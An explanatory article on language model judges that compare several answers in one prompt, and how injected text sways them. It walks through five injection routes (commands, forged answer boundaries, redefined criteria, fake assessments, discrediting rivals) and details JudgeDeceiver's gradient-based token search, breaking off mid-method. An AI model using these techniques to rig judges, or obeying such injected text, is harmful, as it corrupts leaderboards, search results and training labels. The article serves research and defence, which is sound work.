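# Language model judges that compare several answers in one prompt, and how text injected into an answer can sway them

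## How does a language model judge compare several answers in one prompt?

A language model judge is a large language model that grades texts, or chooses between them, in place of a human reader. The texts are usually answers that other language models have written to the same question. In a single-prompt comparison, the operator (whoever runs the judge) pastes the question and two or more candidate answers into one text, the judge prompt, and the judge replies with the label of the answer it rates best. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice similarly. The main alternative is separate scoring, in which each candidate answer gets its own judge prompt and ordinary software compares the scores.

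People used to do this grading, and still do for some purposes. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by human votes, typically needs weeks or months to gather enough votes on a new model, according to Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, note that this works poorly for open-ended questions. Two good answers to such a question may have few words in common. A language model judge is cheap, works at any scale, and produces rankings that correlate well with Chatbot Arena's. But Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, point out that a judge can agree with people in aggregate and still change its verdict on individual items.

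### Who writes the text, and what winning is worth

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of these judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge compares each tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The leaderboards then publish the tested model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. The tested model's developer supplies its answers. A high win rate helps promote a new release, which is why Zheng and colleagues asked how little a submission has to contain to get one.

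Judges also produce preference labels for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark which of several answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those marks, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a judge marks the preferences instead. The answers come from a language model, often the one being trained, and training makes that model more likely to produce answers like the ones the judge prefers. Shi and colleagues consider an outside attacker who spreads malicious data online, hoping to disrupt this stage of training and pull the finished model away from human values.

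A developer can also have one or more models write many solutions to a problem and let a judge pick which one to use. Li and colleagues describe systems of cooperating AI agents that work this way. The developer owns every sample, so ordinarily no outsider gains from the choice. But if a sample includes text copied from a web page or file, the author of that text may care a lot about which sample the judge picks.

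When a judge compares search results or software tools, it reads text written by outsiders who can profit from winning. A search engine built on a language model retrieves a set of pages and has a judge decide which best fits the query. Whoever runs each website controls the text being judged, and winning brings them readers or influence over what readers believe. An AI agent that can call outside tools chooses one for each request based on descriptions written by the tools' makers. According to Shi and colleagues, a maker whose description wins more often stands to gain clicks, profit and a reputation for technical superiority.

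In three of these uses (leaderboards, search and tools), the person who benefits from the verdict also has full control over part of the text that the judge reads.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Judge prompts differ a lot in length, but most have the same parts in the same order. Here is an invented example with three candidate answers.

```
Below are a question and three answers to it.
Decide which answer explains the matter best.

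Question: Why does bread go stale?

Answer 1: Because it dries out.

Answer 2: This happens mostly because the starch slowly crystallizes again after baking, which makes the crumb firm even when the loaf has lost little water.

Answer 3: Because the yeast dies.

Which answer is best? Reply with its number only.
```

The two sentences at the top are the header instruction, *h*, which states the task. The question, *q*, comes next. The labels "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and "Answer 3" are boundary markers, and they show where each candidate answer begins. The last line is the tail instruction, *t*, which asks for the verdict and fixes its format. In symbols, the whole comparison is

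J(h, q, r₁, …, rₙ, t) = k

where r₁ to rₙ are the candidate answers in the order shown and k is the place of the winner. For the bread question, a judge that knows its chemistry should give J(h, q, r₁, r₂, r₃, t) = 2.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same step as E(p_h ⊕ q ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ rₙ ⊕ p_t) = o_k, where p_h and p_t are the header and tail, o_k is the judge's verdict, and ⊕ means that one string of text directly follows another. This notation is closer to what happens than J(h, q, r₁, …, rₙ, t), whose commas suggest separate inputs. The operator's software may well store the parts separately, but the model receives one continuous text. The boundary markers are part of that text and are made of the same characters as the rest of it.

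Operators vary in how carefully they mark where each answer begins and ends. Shi and colleagues' example prompt puts a label such as "Output (A)" before each answer and nothing after it, so one answer ends where the next label starts. The main prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) puts a line in square brackets before and after each answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 wraps each answer in triple quotation marks inside a small structured record.

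The AlpacaEval template, which Zheng and colleagues reprint in full, is a real judge prompt that has been used to rank many models. Its outline is as follows.

1. A system message gives the judge its role, an efficient assistant that picks the best language model by the quality of its responses, and mentions that the results will feed a leaderboard.
2. The main message opens by asking for that leaderboard. It announces that prompts and model outputs will follow, and asks for the output that is best from a human point of view.
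3. Under the heading "Instruction" stands the question, in triple quotation marks. The benchmark has 805 of these.
4. Under the heading "Model Outputs", a sentence explains that the outputs are in no particular order and that each has its own identifier. Two records follow. The first has the identifier "m" and the second "M", each with one answer in triple quotation marks.
5. Under the heading "Task", the judge gets its instruction again, now in terms of quality and relevance, along with a demand to reply with one identifier and nothing else, not even a space or a quotation mark.
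6. The last line is a heading for the best model's identifier, with nothing beneath it. The judge's reply fills the gap.

By default, the rival's answer is in the first record and the tested model's submission is in the second, so the submission wins when the judge writes "M". Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from late 2023, as the judge in their experiments. The judge compared every submission with an answer that the same model had written.

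Items 1 and 2 of that outline make up the header instruction, which comes before the answers, and items 5 and 6 make up the tail, which comes after them. Each does a job that the other cannot. Most language models process text from left to right, and what they compute for a given word depends only on the words before it. Without a header, the judge would process every answer before reaching any instruction to compare them. The tail is useful because the model's reply continues the text, and several long answers can put thousands of words between the header and the start of the reply. The tail puts the request close to the reply, which matters most when the reply must follow a strict format. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gives the verdict format twice in identical words, once before the answers and once after them.

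Repeating an instruction after untrusted data is also a known defence against prompt injection. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this "sandwich prevention". In *RAISED* (2026), which is about AI agents that call tools, the software adds a reminder of the user's task after every tool response, so that the trusted task is the last thing the model reads before it writes. A judge prompt that puts an instruction after the answers has the same structure, even if its author didn't intend it as a defence.

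### From reply to verdict

The judge replies in text, but leaderboards are built from numbers, so the last step is parsing, in which ordinary software finds the verdict in the reply. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, treats this conversion as a regular stage of any judging system. The required format varies, and in AlpacaEval it is a single letter. The Arena-Hard-Auto prompt has the judge write its own answer first, then an explanation, and finally one of five labels that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the judge must reply with a small JSON record (a common data format) containing the number of the better response and a brief reason.

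A judge's replies do not always fit the required format. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which grades answers about the security of mobile phone networks, checks each reply with a strict pattern match and allows up to three retries if it is malformed. A reply that still fails is left out of the average rather than given a default score. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one Claude Sonnet model gave unreadable replies in 43 percent of its attempts at a preference task, although most of the judges listed had rates of a few percent or less. A strict parser catches only malformed replies, so if the judge writes "M" for a bad reason, the software still records a win for "M".

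### Lists, pairs and separate scores

Li and colleagues call judging pointwise when a prompt contains one candidate, pairwise when it contains two, and listwise when it contains more. They also classify it by output, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking of them all, or a selection of the best. The formula above covers pairwise and listwise selection. In pointwise scoring, the judge instead uses a separate prompt to map each answer rᵢ to a score sᵢ, and software then picks the i with the highest score. MT-Bench, another well-known benchmark, has judges score single answers this way from 1 to 10.

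The designs differ widely in cost. Suppose an operator has eight answers to one question and wants the best.

| Design | Judge calls for n answers | Calls for 8 answers | Prompts that contain a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate scoring | n | 8 | 1 |
| Each answer against a fixed outside rival, both orders | 2n | 16 | 2 |
| All pairs, one order each | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 7 |
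| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 14 |

Operators generally pay for the amount of text as well as the number of calls. With eight answers, a single list and separate scoring each send eight answers to the judge in total, while comparing every pair in both orders sends 112, counting repeats. With sixteen answers, the number of calls for pairs rises from 56 to 240, while the list still needs only one call if it fits in the prompt.

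Designs that use fewer judge calls have drawbacks. If all eight answers are in one list, the judge must weigh them at once, and there is no second verdict to check the result against. If the judge scores each answer without seeing the others, a small difference between two good answers can be lost to rounding, and on a five-point scale at least two of the eight must share a score. Comparing answers in pairs gives the most information, but the results may not produce a consistent ranking, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Leaderboards avoid much of this by comparing every model with the same rival, but running all 805 AlpacaEval questions with the answers in both orders would still take 1,610 calls for each tested model.

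### Position bias and the order swap

The reason for running both orders is position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the list. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often favoured whichever answer came first. *Judging the Judges* examined the effect in pairs and longer lists, across 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. It measures separately whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether the same answer still wins after a change of order, and whether the changes favour one position. Random variation would show up in the first measure as well as the second. The study concludes that position bias is not due to chance and varies considerably between judges and tasks. The bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, who review earlier work on it, and those are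 the cases in which an operator most needs the judge.

The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders. The operator runs J(h, q, a, b, t) and then J(h, q, b, a, t). If the judge rates answer *a* higher, the first call should return 1 and the second should return 2. If both return 1, the judge has picked whichever answer came first. Li and colleagues describe the common rule for such cases, which is to record a tie. An operator can also average the two verdicts. Under either rule, a judge that always picks the first answer gives neither side an advantage, because every pair ends in a tie or half a win for each answer.

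Trying every order is easy with two answers, but eight answers have 40,320 possible orders. A workable compromise is to rotate the list so that each answer occupies each place once. This takes eight calls, as many as scoring each answer separately, but most answers keep the same neighbours throughout. *AutoSec-RAN* instead keeps the order of the parts fixed in every prompt. The bias remains but applies evenly, which is enough when each prompt holds one candidate beside a reference answer. A fixed order would not help when a prompt compares two candidates, because one must come first.

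The first version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark always showed the correct candidate first. Most judges got a perfect stability score, but a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked the same as a flawless one. After review, they withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark so that every pair appears in both orders. In the new data, the judges chose the first-placed candidate a median of 52 percent of the time on one pairwise task and 50 percent on the other. The recent judges in that study therefore show no strong general lean towards the first answer, although a judge whose lean changes from question to question would also come out near half.

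### How much the wording of the instructions matters

The order of the answers and the phrasing of the instructions should not affect a judge's verdict. The rebuilt benchmark measures the effect of phrasing, using 880 human-labeled items and 25 judge models from eight developers. In two of its four tasks, the judge compares two texts and picks the passage that better fits a topic ("relevance") or the response that people preferred ("preference"). In the other two, the judge sees one text at a time and decides whether a statement is true ("factuality") or rates how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5 ("coherence").

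Each item comes with two versions of the instruction that are meant to ask for the same thing. In one pair, the first version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both want a yes or a no. The item itself stays identical to the last character. A judge's agreement across the two wordings is

JSS = (number of items with the same verdict under both wordings) / (number of items)

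Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so Bellibatlu and colleagues send the same prompt a second time and measure that agreement too. Their main result is the difference:

ΔJSS = JSS(reworded) − JSS(repeated)

A value of −0.05 means that rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points more than repetition alone does. None of this measures accuracy, because a judge that makes the same errors under both wordings still counts as fully stable.

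Averaged over judges, the loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factuality, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. The threshold for a loss large enough to matter in practice had been set at 2 points. Because models from one developer tend to share quirks, several models from the same company were not counted as independent evidence. With that correction, the losses for coherence and factuality are clearly above the threshold. For preference and relevance, the two pairwise tasks, the evidence is not strong enough to establish that the loss exceeds 2 points, although the best estimates are above it.

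The data only partly support the conclusion that choosing between answers is more reliable than scoring them. Collapsing the five coherence grades into "high" and "low" reduced the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4, which is close to the loss for factuality. Most of the loss therefore comes from the number of grades, since a finer scale makes it easier for a verdict to move to a neighbouring grade. Separate scoring usually uses such a scale, so an operator who chooses it should still expect scores to shift with the phrasing, mostly by one grade.

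The averages also conceal large differences between judges. On preference pairs, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, lost 13.1 points from rewording, while Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.4. But Gemma lost 11.0 points on the five-point coherence task, and it is the judge in *AutoSec-RAN*, where it gives scores rather than choosing between answers. Model size was a poor predictor of stability. Three Qwen 3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not rank in order of size on any task.

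The set of judges tested skews towards small and mid-sized models and includes none from OpenAI. Nobody independent checked whether the paired instructions call for the same judgment, so part of the measured loss could come from differences in meaning. Still, a few points either way seems a fair estimate of how much innocent rewording shifts results on pairwise choices. Anyone testing an attack on a judge should therefore use the same header and tail in the clean and attacked runs. Otherwise, a shift of that size could come from the operator's own phrasing.

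### Injected text and attack success

Rewording by an operator is harmless in intent, but someone else writes the candidate answers, and that person may want to win. Liu and colleagues give the standard definition of prompt injection. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction and some data, and an attacker alters the data so that the model carries out a task of the attacker's choosing instead. In their running example, a hiring manager uses a language model to check résumés for three years of experience with a certain programming library. An applicant without the experience adds a line telling the model to answer yes. The line can be white on a white page, so that a human reader misses it but the software that extracts the text does not.

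People do hide instructions to AI models in documents that will be assessed. In late July 2026, a man with a lawsuit before a Connecticut court filed papers containing instructions in 3-point white type that told any AI model reading them to agree with him (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*). The court does not use AI to process documents, but someone working there noticed the odd white space, and the man lost his right to file electronically (SC Media, 2026, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court document*).

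In a single-prompt comparison the data are the question and the candidate answers, and the attacker controls one of the answers, say rᵢ. The attacker adds injected text *s*, words meant to steer the judge and not to answer the question, and hopes for

J(h, q, r₁, …, rᵢ ⊕ s, …, rₙ, t) = i

whatever the other answers contain. The attacker's goal here has an awkward property. In many prompt injections the hijacked model does something visibly odd, such as returning a summary when the user asked for a spam check. A hijacked judge returns the label of one of the answers, which is exactly what an honest judge returns, so the reply alone gives no sign that anything went wrong.

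Researchers report the results of injection experiments as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the judge picks the attacker's answer. Studies count trials and wins differently. One might count each question once, while another counts the two orders of a pair separately, requires a win in both orders, or leaves out questions that the attacker's answer would have won without the injected text. These choices can change the rate a lot even when the judge and the attack stay the same.

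The success rate should also be compared with a baseline, which is how often the answer would win without the injected text. An answer as good as its single rival wins about half the time, and one of eight equally good answers wins about one time in eight. A success rate of 60 percent would therefore be a small gain for the attacker with two answers and a much larger one with eight. If the attacker starts from a plainly wrong answer, the baseline is close to zero, so the injected text accounts for nearly all of the wins.

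## Why can text inside one answer decide the whole comparison?

The judge receives its instructions and the candidate answers as one text, and the attacker writes part of it. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. The word "best" gets the same embedding whether the operator wrote it in the instruction at the end of the prompt or an attacker wrote it in Answer 3.

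Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, measured how much vocabulary instructions and data share. They compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user turns from a chat dataset. Depending on the tokenizer, 62 to 82 percent of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user turns.

After the lookup, the model combines information across tokens by attention. At the position where the reply begins, each attention step computes a weighted sum over everything that came before. For a judge prompt, that sum splits into two parts:

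u = Σ aⱼvⱼ (tokens j in the header, question and tail) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (tokens j in the candidate answers)

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j, and aⱼ is the weight the model gives it. The second part can't be zero, because a judge that gave the answers no weight could not compare them. The first part also depends on the answers, because the tail comes after them and the model has already mixed information from them into what it computes for the tail.

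Pant and colleagues also prove that nothing inside a model of this kind can guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection. Part of the proof limits how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV (total variation distance) is 0 when the two kinds look identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would get 5 percent of cases wrong. But the proof only assumes that the two kinds overlap in the deeper layers, and it doesn't rule out a low failure rate. In a small test of five injection techniques, both models that Pant and colleagues tried refused every harmful request.

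Older technologies had the same problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries similarly stop a database engine from running a user's input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models may never get an equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

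An answer can contain the same boundary markers the operator uses, such as "Answer 4", a heading, or three quotation marks in a row. These produce the same tokens as the operator's, so the markers don't reliably separate the answer from the rest of the prompt. Attackers often don't have to guess which markers to copy because, as Shi and colleagues note, benchmarks publish their judge prompts. A token's position doesn't show who wrote it either.

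### What chat roles and ranked instructions add

Chat software gives models some help in telling sources apart. It divides the sequence into messages and gives each a role, such as "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for requests, or "tool" for material fetched from outside. Developers then train the model to follow the instruction from the more privileged role when two conflict. This ranking of roles is called the instruction hierarchy, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system, user, earlier conversation, tool.

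The ranking is about who may give orders. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority to govern that task. Stating in a document that it contains an official decision doesn't give it authority. By that standard, a candidate answer should never govern the comparison, however official it sounds.

Judge prompts often make poor use of the privilege ranking between message types. AlpacaEval, for example, puts the question, both answers and the final instruction in one user message. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that current schemes give equal privilege to every instruction in the same type of message. A command hidden in a submission therefore has the same privilege as the operator's request for a verdict. They also tested whether models can follow finer ranks written into the message itself, with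 up to 12 numbered levels. Frontier models passed only about 40 percent of the 853 tasks. Breaking one rule among many failed a whole task, so the figure doesn't mean that models obey the wrong instruction most of the time. But the conflicts in the test were also obvious, and an attacker would disguise them.

An operator could put the answers in a tool message instead. This should weaken a direct command, but every answer would have the same low authority, and the judge would still be supposed to consider a remark in Answer 3 about Answer 2 as information. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more thorough fix with the same limit. It rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, which distinguishes them from instruction tokens before any other processing. An attacker can't type a rotated embedding, so the rotation does mark the source of the text. But it marks Answer 2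 and Answer 3 in the same way, so it doesn't separate them from each other.

Role labels also affect models less than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical text under different role labels, so that only the labels differed. When they relabeled real user messages as tool output in four open models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text came from a user. The style of the text outweighed its label, and a sentence claiming that the next words came from the user had a similar effect.

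This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the injected command looked least like user text to the model, and 70 percent of the time when it looked most like user text. The models with classifiers had roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish roles better.

### Five routes to the verdict

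*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. Whoever writes a candidate answer is entitled to answer the question, but has no authority over the verdict, the layout of the prompt, the criteria, the grade, or what the judge should believe about the other answers. This test is better than checking for instruction-like wording, which could flag an honest answer about baking because it is full of instructions and miss a harmful answer that contains none.

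The table uses the earlier bread question to show five ways of interfering with those decisions. The attacker controls Answer 3, "Because the yeast dies", and adds the kind of text described on the right.

| Route | What the attacker adds to Answer 3 |
|---|---|
| Command to the judge | An order to reply "3" |
| Forged end or forged new item | A line that looks like the end of Answer 3, then a nonsensical second "Answer 2" |
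| Changed question or added criteria | A note that only answers about yeast are relevant |
| Fake assessment | A report that a panel of bakers gave this answer full marks |
| Discredited rivals | A claim that the author of Answer 2 has withdrawn it |

A bare command is the crudest of these. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) added sentences urging the judge to choose the attacker's answer, which changed about 5 percent of verdicts. Random text of the same length as their other attacks changed a little over 1 percent. They then used an automated search to find the tokens that most raised the probability of the attacker's label, and these changed just over 30 percent. Shuffling tokens from the successful attacks reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The judges had only 3 billion parameters each,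 so the rates are weak evidence about larger ones. But the results do show that text can change a verdict without containing anything that would persuade a human reader.

Forging the end of an answer disguises an injected command better, because the text that follows seems to come from the operator. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a camera advertisement with tiny white text that imitated the end of its own data field, opened a false system heading, and then recommended the camera. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which relevant context is followed by a break and then the injected instruction. Zheng and colleagues also used forged structure in the fixed answer that beat AlpacaEval.

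An attacker can also change the judge's criterion without changing the layout. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models choose the more relevant of two passages, then inserted an attack into the losing passage. One attack added a marker and an order to choose whichever passage contained it, instead of the more relevant one. This reversed 98 percent of 4,096 choices by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The other attack kept the original question but redefined "relevant" to mean containing the marker, and it reversed all 4,096. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, the first attack worked 91 percent of the time and the second only 27 percent. Both attacks used explicit orders, so they overlap with the command route, but a less direct version could present the new criterion as background information.

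A fake assessment gives the judge a ready-made evaluation to use in place of its own. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes an automated attacker promoting a tour company to a model that recommends businesses. The attacker detected that the model relied on rivals' review statistics, so it hid similar figures for its own company in the titles of web links. By the seventh round, the company had risen from unranked to second place. Honest writers also cite ratings, so it can be hard to tell evidence from manipulation. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which has a model score product descriptions for manipulation, treats one plainly stated certification as harmless and many endorsements meant to force a choice as manipulative.

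A fake assessment might work even better if it resembled the judge's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests with forged reasoning for complying, written in the style of the models' private reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and rewriting the same argument in another style cut the success rate to 10 percent. They tested refusals, not verdicts, but a judge that reasons before choosing could plausibly make the same mistake.

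Text in one answer can discredit a rival without giving the judge any instruction. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an AI agent had to choose between two software packages. The description of the worse one, the attacker's, contained a false sentence about the other, such as that its developers had stopped work on it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 90 trials and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 66 of 90. Neither model ever chose it when the sentence was absent. In a version where the agent had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 picked the attacker's package in 43 of 72 trials and GPT-5.5 in none. Labeling each description as its publisher's own words didn't help, and the agents repeated the label but still reasoned from the false claim.

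Louck and colleagues argue that a publisher has no standing to make claims about someone else's package, whether or not they are true. That rule suits software catalogues, where honest descriptions rarely mention a competitor, but it is harder to apply to answers. A good answer to the bread question might add that dying yeast is not the cause, which legitimately counts against Answer 3. That addition answers the question, while a claim that another author withdrew an answer does not.

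False claims may work better than plain commands. Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases, including refund disputes, in which planted text was meant to bring about the same harmful result in up to six ways. Across five models, false claims about the rules, the available options or the current facts succeeded more often on average than text that just stated the attacker's desired outcome.

### What changes when the judge sees the answers separately

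In symbols, separate scoring is

sᵢ = S(h, q, rᵢ, t), winner = the i with the largest sᵢ

For a fixed header, question and tail, the score sᵢ depends only on the answer rᵢ, apart from random variation between calls. If an attacker changes r₃, this doesn't affect s₁ or s₂. The change can make Answer 3 win or lose, but it can't alter the order of Answers 1 and 2.

In a single-prompt comparison, the chance that answer i wins is

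P(i | h, q, r₁, …, rₙ, t)

and r₃ is part of the input for every i. An attacker who changes r₃ can therefore hand the win from Answer 2 to Answer 1 without winning at all. This matters when the aim is to corrupt training labels instead of promoting a particular answer.

Ratings can shift in this way without any attack. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers twice, once alone and once beside responses from six invented people. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when those people were all right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and the sixth showed little change. The judges were rating one answer rather than choosing among several, so this is indirect evidence about comparisons. Still, it shows that neighbouring text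 can change the rating of an unchanged answer, and that no single correction would suit every judge.

With separate scoring, an attacker who can't lower s₁ or s₂ can still raise s₃, and Answer 3 wins if s₃ becomes the largest. The hidden line in Liu and colleagues' résumé example works this way, on a document that the model assesses alone. Commands, forged endings, added criteria and fake assessments can also work on a lone answer. Only discrediting a rival can't, because the rival isn't in the prompt. The top of the scale limits what an attacker can gain. If Answer 2 honestly earns 10 out of 10, an inflated Answer 3 can only tie with it. How much safer separate scoring is in practice depends on how judges behave, which can't be determined from the formulas.

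### How exposure grows with the number of answers

The more authors contribute to one judge prompt, the likelier it is that one of them is an attacker. Suppose a judge compares 16 answers from independent sources, and each has a 2 percent chance of carrying injected text. The 2 percent is only an assumption for the sake of the example. The chance that at least one answer carries injected text is

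1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁶ = 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

or about 28 percent of prompts. With eight answers it would be 15 percent, and with two it would be 4 percent.

Separate scoring doesn't change how often an attacker gets into the pool, and 28 percent of these selections still include at least one bad answer. But because each answer has its own prompt, an honest answer never shares one with injected text. In the single list, an honest answer shares its prompt with injected text about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

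These figures measure how often a judge sees injected text, and most of that text may fail to sway it. They also hold only if the answers come from independent sources. If one developer generates all 16 answers and some copy from the same poisoned web page, the bad answers will appear in the same prompt. Fewer prompts would then contain injected text, but those that did would often contain several copies.

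### Why the last instruction helps

The tail instruction, which keeps the request close to the reply, also gives some protection against injected text. It is particularly useful against a forged ending, because any remaining answers and the real closing question come after the forgery. It also restates the required format, which makes it harder for an injected command to divert the judge to an unrelated task.

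But the tail of the prompt is also made of ordinary tokens, and an attacker who has seen the template can prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the refund disputes, note that repeating a request after untrusted data still relies on the model to apply the intended boundary. Extra rules in the judge prompt have the same limitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) added such rules after early experiments produced outputs that resembled prompt injection. Repeating the request helps least when the injected text doesn't contradict it. If Answer 3 has already led the judge to treat only answers about yeast as relevant, asking again which answer is best will produce the attacker's verdict in the requested format.

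## Can an attacker win without knowing the rival answers?

A website owner doesn't know which other pages a search engine will retrieve for the same query, and a toolmaker can't read descriptions that competitors haven't published yet. An attacker in that position needs injected text that wins against whatever rival answers are in the judge prompt. In March 2024, Shi and colleagues presented JudgeDeceiver, an automated method for finding such text. On two open models, it made answers that normally lost win about nine comparisons in ten.

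The paper has several versions. The first tested two judges, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, and is the source of all of JudgeDeceiver's success rates on them. The version for ACM CCS 2024, a computer security conference, added three case studies.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker knows the question, the wording of the judge prompt and one candidate answer, their own. They don't know what the rival answers say, how many there are, or where in the list their own answer will appear. The unknown position rules out the simplest command, because an order to reply "3" helps only an answer that happens to be third. In symbols, the attacker wants a single text *s* such that

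J(h, q, r₁, …, rᵢ ⊕ s, …, rₙ, t) = i for any i, any n and any rivals

The attacker knows almost nothing about the rival answers but must have the judge's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the method computes gradients through the judge. The first version leaves the weights out of its list of what the attacker knows, but Shi and colleagues describe their results as applying to "white-box" judges, whose internals the attacker can inspect.

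### Practising against stand-in answers

The attacker first generates stand-ins for the rival answers. They write a prompt that asks for a short, accurate answer to the question, have GPT-4 reword it in several ways to make the answers more varied, and use each wording to get an answer from GPT-3.5. The attacker then draws some of these stand-ins at random and adds their own answer to make a practice list of m answers. By default m is 2, so the attacker's answer is compared with one stand-in at a time.

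Stand-ins are useful because decent answers to the same question tend to be similar. For example, most good answers to the bread question will mention starch. Injected text that beats several stand-ins therefore has a fair chance of beating a rival answer the attacker has never seen.

The attacker doesn't know where their answer will appear, so they try it in every position on the practice list. They aim for the verdict "Output (A)" when it is first and "Output (B)" when it is second. They add up the results over all positions, so text that works only in the second position gets a poor total.

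The attacker begins with one practice list. Once the injected text wins in every position on that list, they add another list with different stand-in answers and continue the search on both. Each new list slows the search but makes the text less dependent on the details of any one rival.

### Turning a win into a number

A verdict shows only whether the attack won, so it gives little indication of whether a search is getting closer. Shi and colleagues therefore replace it with a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves, made up of three terms.

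The first covers the whole verdict, *v*, such as a sentence stating that output B is better. If v₁ to v_L are its tokens, then

L_verdict = −log P(v | judge prompt with s) = −Σ log P(vⱼ | judge prompt with s, v₁, …, vⱼ₋₁)

The second term covers only the label token, such as "B":

L_label = −log P(label | judge prompt with s)

With natural logarithms, this loss is 4.6 if the judge gives the attacker's label a probability of 1 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. The label is already part of the verdict, but most of the verdict's other tokens would be the same whoever won, so an attack could reduce the first loss a good deal just by making the judge more likely to use the verdict's wording. The second term puts extra weight on the token that decides the winner.

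The third term makes the injected text look more natural. It is the text's perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds it to predict each token from the ones before:

L_natural = exp(−(1/l) Σ log P(sⱼ | s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁))

Here l is the number of tokens in *s*. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely tokens. Random symbols have a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so some detectors flag text with high perplexity. The formula uses only the injected text, so it doesn't measure whether that text follows sensibly from the answer before it.

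The attacker minimises a weighted sum of all three:

L_total = α L_verdict + β L_label + λ L_natural

A larger λ makes the text read more naturally but leaves the search less freedom to find tokens that sway the judge.

### Searching over tokens with gradients

The injected text in the main experiments has 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts, far too many to try. Even changing one token at a time would give 640,000 options at each step.

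The usual way to minimise a loss in machine learning is to compute its gradient, which shows how a small change in each input number would affect the loss, and then adjust the numbers slightly. Tokens don't allow slight adjustments, since there is nothing halfway between "bread" and "yeast". But the gradient can still suggest which swaps are worth trying. If eⱼ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token at position j, the predicted effect of replacing it with another token e′ is

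ΔL ≈ (e′ − eⱼ) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to eⱼ. One pass back through the judge gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Each round of the search then goes as follows.

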